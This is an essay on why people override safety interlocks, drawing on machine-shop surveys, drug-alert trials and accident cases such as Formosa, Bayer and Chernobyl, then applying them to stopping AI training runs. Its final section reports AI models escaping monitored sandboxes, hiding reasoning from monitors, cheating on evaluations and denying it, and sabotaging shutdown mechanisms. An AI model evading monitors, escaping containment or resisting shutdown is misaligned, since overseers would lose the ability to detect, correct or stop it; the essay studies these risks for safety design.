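In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks during which people most often defeat safeguards. Setting up and adjusting a machine was named by 52.1%, and repairing it by 51.1%. People doing these jobs usually need to see the machine move, and a guard that stops the machine when opened may prevent that.

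Many machines offer no safe way to do such work. European machinery rules allow special modes for working with a guard open, but the inspectors often found that a machine had no suitable one:

| When people defeated the safeguard | Machines | No safe solution for the task | Safe solution available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic operation | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Setting up and other special modes | 82 | 63 | 19 |

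On most of these machines, the work could not be done with the safeguard on, so telling staff to obey the rules would not have solved the problem. Most of the machines in the study (58%) dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main reason for the overrides.

People may also defeat a safeguard when a safe mode exists but doesn't suit the job. Of the 40 machines whose safeguards people defeated in automatic operation despite a safe alternative, 12 were computer-controlled lathes and milling machines. On seven of those 12, the safeguard slowed the work. DGUV gives the example of lathes whose set-up mode turned too slowly for sanding a part, so operators sanded in automatic mode with the safeguard defeated.

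Defeating a safeguard took 12 minutes on average, and respondents thought that 90% of the defeats were quick to reverse. Yet in 69% of cases, operators did not restore the safeguard for automatic operation. A safeguard defeated for half an hour of setup could therefore stay off through weeks of ordinary production.

Disabling a safeguard can also hide the design fault that led operators to disable it. If operators can clear a blockage quickly by disabling a guard, they have little reason to report the blockage, so the company doesn't complain to the manufacturer. Its next machine may have the same fault.

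British research found much the same. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned interviews about computer-controlled machine tools. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* (RR974) reports that managers, supervisors and operators all regarded defeating interlocks as normal. They did it mainly when setting up a machine, testing a new program, removing metal shavings or smoothing rough edges. The study was small, and HSE warns that its findings may not apply to the whole industry, so it is better evidence of why people defeat interlocks than of how many do.

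Procter, in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, gives more of the operators' reasons. Metal shavings quickly marked the clear panels, making the work harder to see, and the guards got in the way of some large or oddly shaped parts. Some operators saved time by clearing shavings without stopping the machine. Procter runs a company that sells machine guards, so has an interest in blaming poor designs, but the German inspectors also found that restricted views and slower work were common complaints.

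The type of safeguard matters for the same reason. In the later German survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 14.9% said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when something interrupts a beam. A light barrier doesn't block the view, and an operator who stays clear of the beam hardly notices it.

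*Machine safety* (2012), Apfeld's article on safety standards in KAN's newsletter, recommends first removing the reason to defeat a safeguard, then making the safeguard harder to defeat, and finally having the machine's controls detect a defeat. Making a safeguard harder to defeat without removing the reason could be risky, because staff who need to finish a job may look for a cruder method. In the later survey, 72.4% of respondents wanted "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part, and 66.9% wanted a clear commitment from management.

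### Why experience can mislead

Operators who work with a defeated safeguard rarely feel in danger. In the 202 German cases, only 7% of operators said they felt unsafe using the machine. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the hazard at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. The British operators knew about the hazards but thought their experience let them work safely without the guards.

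The inspectors' ratings are judgements too, but personal experience is a poor guide to rare accidents. If a defeated guard injures an operator once in every 20,000 working days, about nine in ten operators who work 220 days a year would go ten years without an injury. A company with 100 such operators should expect about 11 injuries in the same period.

The German researchers recorded 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines, but could not attribute all of them to the defeated safeguard. An operator who had never seen an accident or near miss might believe the guard was unnecessary. Managers who collect reports from many machines are better placed to learn about the risk.

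### A drug alert that was hard to override

An obvious way to reduce excessive overrides is to make overriding difficult. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. They wanted to stop clinicians from giving warfarin, a blood thinner, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this was one of the "very, very few" drug interactions known to matter.

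The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one, a "nearly hard stop" blocked the order. Clinicians could get past it only by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or by phoning the pharmacist, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*. In the other group, a pharmacist called the prescriber about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

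The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug that triggered the alert within ten minutes:

| Group | Alerts | Drug not reordered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 | 57.2% |
| Usual practice | 148 | 20 | 13.5% |

After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering the drug under the hard stop were 0.12 times those under usual practice, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.33. The effect was large, but 83 reorders still occurred despite the alert.

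The trial began on 9 August 2006 and was due to last seven months. It ended early, on 13 February 2007, because four patients in the hard-stop group had received urgent treatment late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says the delays harmed none of the patients. The hospitals then abandoned the alert, according to PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

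The ethics board originally objected to the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that leaving half the clinicians without it would be unethical. It let the study go ahead on condition that somebody monitored the patients for harm. Without that condition, the delays might have gone unnoticed for longer.

At the usual success rate of 13.5%, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired result. With the hard stop, 111 did, or 85 more, but it also caused four delays, about one for every 21 extra successes. Whether the hard stop was worthwhile depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have had serious bleeding, and the trial was too small to show that.

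Making a stop harder to override also leaves more false alarms uncorrected, which is the trade-off in the earlier formula for expected loss. The alert was a false alarm for some patients, who needed both drugs. Clinicians had two permitted ways around it, but treatment was still late. A permitted override may be too slow in an emergency, particularly if the person who needs it has to reach someone else first.

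### Too many false alarms

Most drug alerts are less well founded than the one Strom's team tested. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, cites estimates that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which are not clinically relevant. At one large American teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 80% of 7,761 drug allergy alerts in three months of 2002. In a sample of those alerts, the prescribed drug exactly matched the patient's recorded allergy in only 10% of cases.

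A high override rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness. If 95% of alerts are false, a doctor who overrides 90% of them may have made no mistakes. But a doctor who gets used to dismissing alerts may stop reading them and dismiss the real ones too. Almost all the studies in the review still found that alerts improved prescribing, so the high override rates are a better argument for removing useless alerts than for switching off the whole system.

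The evidence that false alarms cause defeats is weaker for factories. Machine Design's *Defeat the Safety Interlock, Lose a Hand* (2014) lists false triggering and unreliable switches among the common excuses, along with convenience and faster production. But in the 2004 German survey, 43% of the reasons respondents gave concerned saving time, pressure to work quickly or higher output. Factories could probably reduce defeats by fitting more reliable switches, but they would also need to make sure the switches don't hold up work.

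Requiring clinicians to respond to every alert is milder than blocking the order, and it may achieve little. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, 2010) tested this with warfarin and a group of common painkillers. Their alert did no better than an ordinary one that clinicians could ignore.

Requiring a written reason for an override can also fail to produce a useful one. US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals required clinicians to give a reason when they overrode an alert about a critical drug interaction. In 53% of cases, the entry was "no reason provided", and reviewers judged only 20% of the reasons useful to a pharmacist checking the order.

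## Accidents in which an interlock was overridden

Surveys can estimate how often people override interlocks, but they don't explain how an override leads to a disaster. For chemical plants, the most detailed explanations come from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot issue fines. Some of the overrides it describes were unauthorized, while supervisors had approved others or made them easy. Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes are less straightforward examples, because the protective system itself did harm.

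### Formosa Plastics, Illinois, 2004

Formosa's plant in Illiopolis made PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, in heated reactors. Each reactor had a valve at the bottom for emptying it. Opening this valve during a reaction could fill the building with explosive vapour, so an interlock held it shut whenever the pressure inside exceeded 10 pounds per square inch (psi), according to the CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007).

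The plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had added an override for emergencies. If a reaction ran out of control and nothing else reduced the pressure, operators had to connect the reactor to an empty one. The interlock would have prevented this, so Borden provided an emergency air supply that could open the valve directly. Each reactor already had a relief device to stop it from bursting, but Borden wanted to avoid using it because it released vinyl chloride outdoors, which the company would have had to report. The override made an outdoor release less likely, but it also allowed vinyl chloride to be released indoors, where it was much more dangerous.

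On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning reactor D306. The CSB concluded that the operator most likely went downstairs to drain the cleaning water, turned to the wrong group of reactors and stopped at D310, which stood in the same position within its own group. D310 was in the middle of a reaction, at about 70 psi, so its bottom valve would not open. The operator probably thought the valve was faulty and used the emergency air supply to open it, without asking a supervisor for the required permission. The operator died in the explosion, so investigators inferred these steps from the equipment and from survivors' accounts.

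The operator would have had to climb the stairs to check whether the reactor was running, because nothing on the lower level showed this and operators there did not normally carry radios. Help had also become harder to find after Formosa bought the plant in 2002 and abolished the position of group leader. Group leaders had assisted operators in each area, and without them there was one shift supervisor for the whole plant.

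About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped. Nobody else knew about the override, so the supervisor and the other operators probably thought equipment had failed. They tried to slow the release by venting the reactor, and the vapour exploded within about five minutes. Five workers died and three suffered serious injuries. Lead investigator Lisa Long said that an immediate evacuation would have saved lives (CSB, 2007). A visible sign that somebody had overridden the interlock might have helped the workers realise that the reactor was emptying into the building.

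The companies had received several warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A hazard analysis recommended that supervisors witness every override and that this one require a supervisor's key | Borden did not carry out the recommendations |
| 1999 | A second analysis recognised that emptying a running reactor could cause a fire | Borden accepted the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient |
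| June 2003 | An operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge emptied the wrong reactor, releasing about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride | Managers at Illiopolis thought their own plant was too different |
| February 2004 | An operator at Illiopolis used the emergency air supply without permission and emptied a running reactor into another tank | Formosa retrained operators and set a deadline of 1 April for a new design |

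Staff met several times but could not agree on a new design. The explosion happened 22 days after the deadline. Retraining operators was the easy part of the response, but it depended on them remembering the rule when they were confused about where they were.

The CSB recommended that Formosa set company-wide rules for approving overrides, design its processes so that one human error could not cause a catastrophe, and act promptly on near misses. By then, Formosa's three other PVC plants had begun to require a manager's signature, alternative safeguards and a new review every 24 hours for overrides. The CSB thought such a policy, combined with physical control over the emergency air hoses, would probably have prevented the explosion.

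Physical locks can fail too. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, reactor valves had two locks, with one key for the cleaning operator and another for the control room operator. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key, as the policy required, and stayed at the controls, so only the cleaning operator saw which valve was being opened. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor and unlocked its valve, releasing about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

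### Bayer CropScience, West Virginia, 2008

At Bayer's pesticide plant in the town of Institute, operators had got used to overriding an interlock because a heater was too weak. The plant made methomyl, an ingredient of the insecticide Larvin, and broke down leftover methomyl in a vessel of hot solvent so that it could burn the waste as fuel. The CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains that methomyl breaks down as it enters hot solvent but accumulates in cooler solvent, where it may later break down so fast that the heat and gas burst the vessel. Interlocks therefore kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was circulating and had reached its operating temperature, about 135 °C.

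Operators told the investigators that the heater could only reach about 130 °C. During start-ups, some of them overrode the temperature interlock and began feeding methomyl when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cool. The reaction then supplied the missing heat. These overrides were not permitted, and the control system required a password to make them. But supervisors commonly left their accounts logged in so that operators could get past troublesome safety systems, and the operators did not have to hide what they were doing.

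In August 2008, the plant was restarting after a long shutdown, with a new control system and a new vessel. Managers had set no firm deadline, but stocks of methomyl were running low, and many staff had been working 60 to 70 hours a week. The CSB could not establish whether fatigue contributed. Operators overrode the temperature interlock, as they usually did, and programmers had left the flow interlock overridden. Nobody had first filled the vessel with clean solvent. Faults elsewhere in the plant had also raised the share of methomyl in the feed from a normal maximum of about 22% to as much as 40%.

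The feed began at about 4 am on 28 August. When an operator started the circulation pump that evening, the liquid was between 60 and 65 °C, at least 70 degrees too cool. Its temperature then began to rise. The control room operator believed the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat came from the methomyl. The vessel exploded at 10:33 pm.

Two workers died after going to find out why the pressure was rising, and eight other people were treated for possible chemical exposure. The authorities told about 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The 5,700-pound vessel flew north-east into the production unit. A tank about 70 feet to the south-west could hold 37,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The CSB concluded that some of the chemical might have escaped if the vessel had flown the other way and hit the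 top of the tank's protective shield.

The operators could learn little about this start-up from earlier ones. They had learned that starting 5 or 10 degrees early was harmless, but overriding the interlock removed the check at every temperature. If engineers had found 125 °C safe and reset the interlock to that temperature, operators could have continued their usual practice and the valve would still have stayed shut on 28 August. A stronger heater would have removed the reason for the override.

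In its 2005 hazard analysis, Bayer had considered a runaway reaction in the vessel, but assumed that the interlocks would be working and operators would follow the procedure. The analysts knew that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system, but recommended nothing to prevent this. The CSB advised Bayer to examine, for every accident scenario, the risk that somebody would deliberately override the safeguards. It also called for an independent study of the control rooms, covering fatigue, training and the design of the controls.

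### Sterigenics, California, 2004

At Sterigenics in Ontario, California, staff asked for and got permission to skip a safety step. The plant sterilised medical products in sealed chambers filled with ethylene oxide, a gas that can burn at any concentration above 2.6%. At the end of each cycle, the system pumped out part of the gas and then flushed the chamber several times with nitrogen or air. The CSB's *Sterigenics* (2006) describes these flushes, called gas washes, as the main protection against an explosion. Opening the chamber door also opened a vent to a pollution-control device with an open flame, so the control system was supposed to finish the washes before anyone opened the door.

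Managers could change a cycle with a password, and the maintenance supervisor had one for repair work. On 19 August 2004, technicians who were looking for a fault ran a test with 125 pounds of gas and no products in the chamber. They were eager to return it to service and asked to skip the washes. The supervisor agreed and told one of them the password. They all believed that the washes only removed gas that the products had absorbed, so an empty chamber didn't need them. In fact, the first extraction removes only about 60% of the gas, which left

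125 × 0.4 = 50 pounds

in the chamber. The CSB estimated the concentration at 18%, about seven times the level at which the gas can burn.

When a technician opened the door slightly, gas alarms sounded, but too late for anyone to shut down the flame. The explosion tore off both chamber doors, each weighing more than 4,000 pounds, and threw one of them about 75 feet. Flying glass injured four people in the control room. Three to seven people normally worked near the chambers during a shift, but none was there at the time. The plant was out of operation for nine months.

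Unlike the operator at Formosa, the technicians asked their supervisor first. This didn't prevent the accident, because the supervisor shared their mistake and no instrument in the chamber measured the gas. Senior engineers understood the danger, but the maintenance supervisor had joined the company after a 1997 training session that explained it.

Sterigenics had also inherited some misplaced confidence in its control system. The original hazard analysis, from 1993, considered what would happen if a door opened with gas inside and listed the consequence as "no effect", because automatic controls would prevent harm. After a similar explosion at a sister plant in 1997, the previous owner drew up corrective actions for all its plants. Managers at Ontario thought their automated chambers made such an accident impossible.

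The CSB recommended that everyone with a password have enough training and experience to make safe decisions. It also recommended that the plant consider measuring the gas continuously and connecting the sensors to alarms or interlocks. Measuring the gas seems the better protection because it doesn't depend on what the supervisor believes. Sterigenics already had a suitable instrument on some of its chambers, but not on this one.

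Analysts at all three companies had treated an interlock as dependable although staff could easily override it. The effect on the risk can be large. Suppose an analyst assumes that an interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed, but operators leave it overridden during one start-up in five. If those start-ups are no more or less dangerous than others, the true chance of failure is

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.01) = 20.8%,

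about 21 times the analyst's figure. Better equipment would hardly reduce it, since nearly all the failures would come from overrides.

### Kuraray, Texas, 2018

On 19 May 2018, pressure rose too high in a reactor that was starting up after maintenance at Kuraray's plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas. The emergency relief system opened and released 2,347 pounds of flammable ethylene in less than three minutes. The relief pipe pointed sideways into an area where contractors were working, and their welding probably ignited the gas. The fire injured 23 people, some of whom jumped from the second or third storey to escape.

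The CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) lists the disabling of safety interlocks among 17 safety issues, along with poor alarm management, inadequate training and the presence of workers who were not needed for the start-up. With so many contributing problems, it is hard to say how much difference an active interlock would have made. The direction of the pipe clearly mattered a great deal, because the release would have been much less likely to burn the workers if the pipe had pointed upwards, away from them.

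### An irradiator in San Salvador, 1989

Industrial irradiators sterilise medical products with intense radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in San Salvador* describes an accident at an irradiation plant near San Salvador. The radiation came from cobalt-60 in a movable rack, and interlocks were supposed to keep people out of the room unless the rack was in its shielded position.

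The rack jammed in the exposed position at about 2 am on 5 February 1989. The operator overrode the safety systems, which had already deteriorated, and went in with two other workers to free the rack by hand. *Analysis of the Radiation Accident in El Salvador* (Melara, 2019) describes the plant's safety procedures as few and inadequate, and adds that the two helpers came from a neighbouring department. They were therefore less likely to know that it was dangerous to be there. There was no approved override for this situation. The operator could get in because the protection was already weak, and according to *San Salvador irradiator accident, 1989* (Johnston, 2005), somebody had disabled the radiation monitors.

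All three men developed acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very high dose. Two had leg and foot injuries so severe that they needed amputations, and Johnston records one death. According to Melara, a second event exposed four more workers.

A jammed rack is foreseeable, and someone eventually has to free it. The IAEA safety poster *Industrial Irradiators* lists safeguards including a door lock and warning lights that respond to a radiation monitor inside the room, and an alarm that alerts another trained person on the site if somebody opens the door while the source is exposed. The second person is important because an operator alone at night may have nobody to question a bad idea.

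In its report on a fatal accident at an Israeli irradiator in 1990, the IAEA notes that people had also circumvented safety systems before serious accidents of the same kind in Italy in 1975 and Norway in 1982.

### Chernobyl, 1986

INSAG-7, a 1992 report on Chernobyl by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, found that the rules had allowed some of the operators' best-known overrides, and that the design of the reactor's emergency shutdown was a major cause of the disaster. The report corrected much of the common account, which focuses on operators switching off safety systems, as well as parts of the group's own 1986 report.

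The operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. They isolated the emergency core cooling system, which floods the reactor with water if a large pipe breaks. They also blocked a trip that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped.

| Step | Did the rules allow it? | Part in the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating the emergency cooling | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval, which the operators had | None, according to INSAG-7 |
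| Blocking the turbine trip | Yes, the procedures required it at such low power | Uncertain |
| Running at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700 or more | No general rule forbade it, but it departed from the test plan | Made the reactor less stable |
| Running with too few control rods in the core | No | Made the emergency shutdown dangerous |

Control rods absorb neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear reaction going, so pushing the rods into the core slows the reaction. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the operators had only about eight. They had withdrawn the others to keep the power up. No instrument in front of them continuously displayed this number, and nobody had told them that it affected whether the emergency shutdown would work.

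The danger came from the design of the rods, each of which had a section of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with more than a metre of water below it. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs some neutrons and graphite absorbs very few, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. The effect was small when only a few rods were withdrawn, but the operators were about to insert nearly all of them at once. The rods took about 18 seconds to go all the way in.

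An operator at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23:40 am on 26 April 1986. Three seconds later, instruments registered that the power was too high and rising too fast. Explosions soon destroyed the reactor, and about 30 workers and firefighters died within months. Operators had blocked the interlock that would have shut down the reactor automatically when the turbine tripped. It is uncertain whether this interlock would have prevented the accident, because it would have acted about half a minute earlier but inserted the same control rods as the button.

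Engineers had seen the effect during tests of similar reactors in 1983. The designers told other plants about it and promised changes, but had not made them before the accident. INSAG-7 blamed the combination of the reactor's physics, the design of the rods and the unusual state the operators had put the reactor in. It put more weight than the 1986 report did on design and on poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Engineers later modified the rods in the remaining reactors of this type, made the shutdown faster and required more rods to stay in the core.

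The cooling system stayed isolated for about 11 hours, much longer than the test needed, because the grid controller had asked for a delay. INSAG-7 treated this as a sign of a weak safety culture, even though the isolation did not cause the accident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a strong argument for making some overrides easy. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the original version of MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight. Pilots could stop it with two switches that cut electric power to the part of the tail that MCAS controlled.

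On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew switched it off with the cut-out switches, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely. According to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the crew's notes for the maintenance staff did not mention using the switches. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. They repeatedly pulled the nose back up but did not switch MCAS off, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

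By the time of the second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told pilots about the switches. The crew used them, which disconnected both MCAS and the electric motor that adjusts the tail. The aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the wheel that adjusts the tail by hand. They needed the motor to recover, but when they restored the electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

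Regulators let the aircraft return to service only after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot push the nose down with more force than a pilot can counteract by pulling back. These changes make a false activation less likely and less harmful, so crews depend less on using the switches in time.

The right balance depends on what is lost if a false activation continues (*c* in the earlier formula). At a chemical reactor this is usually some production, but in an aircraft whose own controls are pushing it towards the ground, it is the lives of everyone on board. An override that takes several minutes to approve would therefore be sensible at Formosa but too slow for a pilot.

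### What accident cases cannot show

Investigators usually work backwards from an accident, and can show that an override helped cause it. At Formosa, for instance, the valve would have stayed shut without the override. But they cannot work out from accidents alone how often overrides lead to harm, because overrides that end well are rarely investigated. At Bayer, the CSB learned about the earlier, harmless overrides only because it was investigating an explosion. Investigators examined the successful override on the flight to Jakarta because the same aircraft crashed the next day.

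Even a large collection of accidents would need something to compare it with. Suppose that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, the average estimate in the German survey, and that half of all accidents happened on those machines. Accidents would then be

(50 / 27.2) / (50 / 72.8) = 2.7

times as common on them as on the other machines. If only 27.2% of accidents happened on them, the ratio would be 1, and the figures would give no sign that defeating safeguards mattered. A report that overrides played a part in half of all accidents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common they are on an ordinary day.

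Accident reports on gamma irradiators are consistent with very different estimates of the risk per override. The IAEA counted more than 160 large gamma irradiators around the time of the accident in Israel, and named four serious accidents between 1975 and 1990 in which people had circumvented safety systems. If staff at 160 plants had each overridden an interlock once a year for those 15 years, there would have been 2,400 overrides, and one in 600 would have led to a serious accident. If they had done it every week, the figure would have been about one in 31,000.

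The benefits of overrides are even harder to count. When an operator overrides a faulty trip and prevents an accident, there may be nothing to investigate and no record of the danger. Accident files will therefore tend to make overrides look worse than they are. They can also make overrides look better than they are, because a company may record an injury as a worker's mistake without checking whether the interlock was active.

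Knowing the outcome can also distort an investigation. Investigators can find and blame a broken rule more easily than a design fault, which may take years to understand. The 1986 report on Chernobyl described several permitted steps as violations, and this was corrected only six years later. When the person who used the override has died, as at Formosa, even a careful account of their reasoning is only probable.

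Better estimates would need a record of every override and whether the alarm was real. Bypass logs could supply part of this record, but they would miss interlocks that people disabled without logging it. Inspectors could find some of these by checking a random sample of machines, whether or not anyone had been hurt on them.

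## How the risks differ in AI laboratories

Most of the evidence about overrides comes from places where the dangers are heat, pressure or moving metal. A halted training cluster is much safer than a halted reactor, so a shutdown is easier to justify. But alarms in an AI laboratory are less reliable, people can copy the hazard, and a model can sometimes access the shutdown controls.

### What stays dangerous after a stop

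A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it has shut down, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to give off heat, about 6% of full power in the first seconds and roughly 0.5% a day later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, that is about 180 megawatts just after a shutdown and 15 megawatts the next day. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled their backup power and three cores melted.

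Chemical plants can have a similar problem, because an abrupt stop can itself cause a dangerous release. Trained operators therefore have to shut the plant down in the right order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares this with how people stop escalators, railways and AI agents.

Stopping a training cluster does not leave behind the physical hazards that shutting down a chemical plant can. The chips stop producing heat when they lose power, and the charge left in a rack drains within minutes. Stopping a run by mistake wastes money but endangers nobody. A laboratory can therefore let many more people stop a run than a chemical company could safely let shut down a plant, and it can let them act on weaker evidence.

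The stability of a halted cluster is also a reason to make the shutdown harder to override. Unlike the pilots of a 737 MAX, a laboratory has time to wait for approval, because it is hard to think of an emergency in which a training run has to restart within minutes.

The risks are different for models in public use. If a hospital relies on a model to sort emergency patients, or a telephone company uses one to manage its network, a false stop could lead to deaths. Such a model needs a quick override or, preferably, a fallback that doesn't depend on AI, which Perez also recommends. Stopping even an ordinary agent halfway through a task can cause problems. An agent moving records between two databases might leave both incomplete, and Perez notes that many agents can't undo their work.

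If a laboratory trains models and serves customers from the same building, cutting the building's power would stop the training run safely, but stopping the service that way could be dangerous. The power cut might also switch off the monitors that watch agents elsewhere.

### A trip signal that needs interpreting

The temperature interlock at Bayer's pesticide plant only had to check whether a liquid had reached about 135 °C, and technicians can test such a sensor against a known temperature. An AI laboratory's monitors have to detect whether a model is doing something that nobody intended, and no instrument measures that. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release, says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

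Monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's report of 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads the written reasoning has less to check.

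Recent models are also better at leaving specific things out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, managed 32%. These figures leave out the runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about

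0.36 × 0.45 = 16%

of all its runs in the weakest one. AISI was testing a version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The test is better evidence of a trend than of how often a real laboratory's monitors would fail.

An engineer who doubts an alarm at a chemical plant can check a second gauge. Staff at an AI laboratory can similarly ask the model what it was doing, but its answer may be unreliable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, and when asked, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

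Suppose that an alert has a 10% chance of being real, and that the model would admit real wrongdoing half the time and never confess falsely. If it denies everything, the chance that the alert is real falls only to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%.

That is still more than 20 times the threshold of 0.225% in the earlier example, so the laboratory should stop the run anyway.

Adding AI monitors may help less than adding sensors to a reactor does. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to use one advanced AI agent to watch another. Three monitors built on the same model could all be fooled by the same trick, just as three sensors from one factory can share a fault. Monitors that check different things, such as reasoning, actions and network traffic, are less likely to fail together.

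AISI adjusted its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and warns that the monitor may miss some cases, so its counts are minimums. A laboratory that tunes its monitors to interrupt researchers less often may also miss more real problems.

A weak alarm is a reason to make stopping easier, because people should be able to act on a suspicion when no monitor has raised an alert. It is also a reason to make overrides harder, at least when the case for continuing rests on the model's own account. But some signals in a laboratory are nearly as clear as a pressure reading. If a training environment is supposed to be offline, any outside connection is a fault, whatever the model intended. A laboratory could stop the run automatically when it detects such a connection, and allow a restart only after someone has explained how the connection happened.

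### Finding every copy

A reactor vessel stays where it is, but the weights of a model are a file. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it would take

(2 × 10¹² × 8) / 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. After that, shutting down the first site has no effect on the copy.

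Even copies inside one company can be hard to find. OpenAI found one last running checkpoint ten days after the alert in July. A model in development may exist as dozens of checkpoints and as versions that other teams have trained further, in storage that several groups control. If a search has a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, the chance of finding all of them is 82% for 20 copies (0.99²⁰) and 37% for 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰). A register of copies would help, provided that the software cannot save weights anywhere without adding an entry.

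Copies of a model outside the company are harder to stop. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) examine what governments would need for a coordinated halt. They consider it very challenging to prevent the use of a powerful model once malicious actors or the public have its weights. Most of the plans they examine therefore rely on keeping the weights secure, limiting their release, and finding the chips, which are easier to track than files.

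| Measure | How ready the technology is |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres regularly | High |
| Limiting the public release of weights | High |
| Securing weights against theft | Medium |
| Chips that prove their own location | Low |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

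These ratings are preliminary estimates from July 2025. "High" means only that no technical obstacle remains, and governments may still be unwilling to act. Chip tracking can reveal where somebody might be running a large model, but it cannot detect a copy in storage, which uses no accelerators, or a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

An early stop is more valuable when a model can be copied, because a laboratory that waits may lose the chance to stop every copy. Someone with a copy can also restart the model elsewhere without touching the switch, so a laboratory that makes the override harder has to control access to the weights as strictly as access to the power, as OpenAI did for the prototype involved in July.

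### When the model can act on the switch

A train resists stopping only through its momentum, as Perez puts it, but a capable agent may understand a shutdown and try to prevent it. Theorists have long expected this because an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so it may have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

Perez describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that included more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even though the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, which takes priority over the user's messages.

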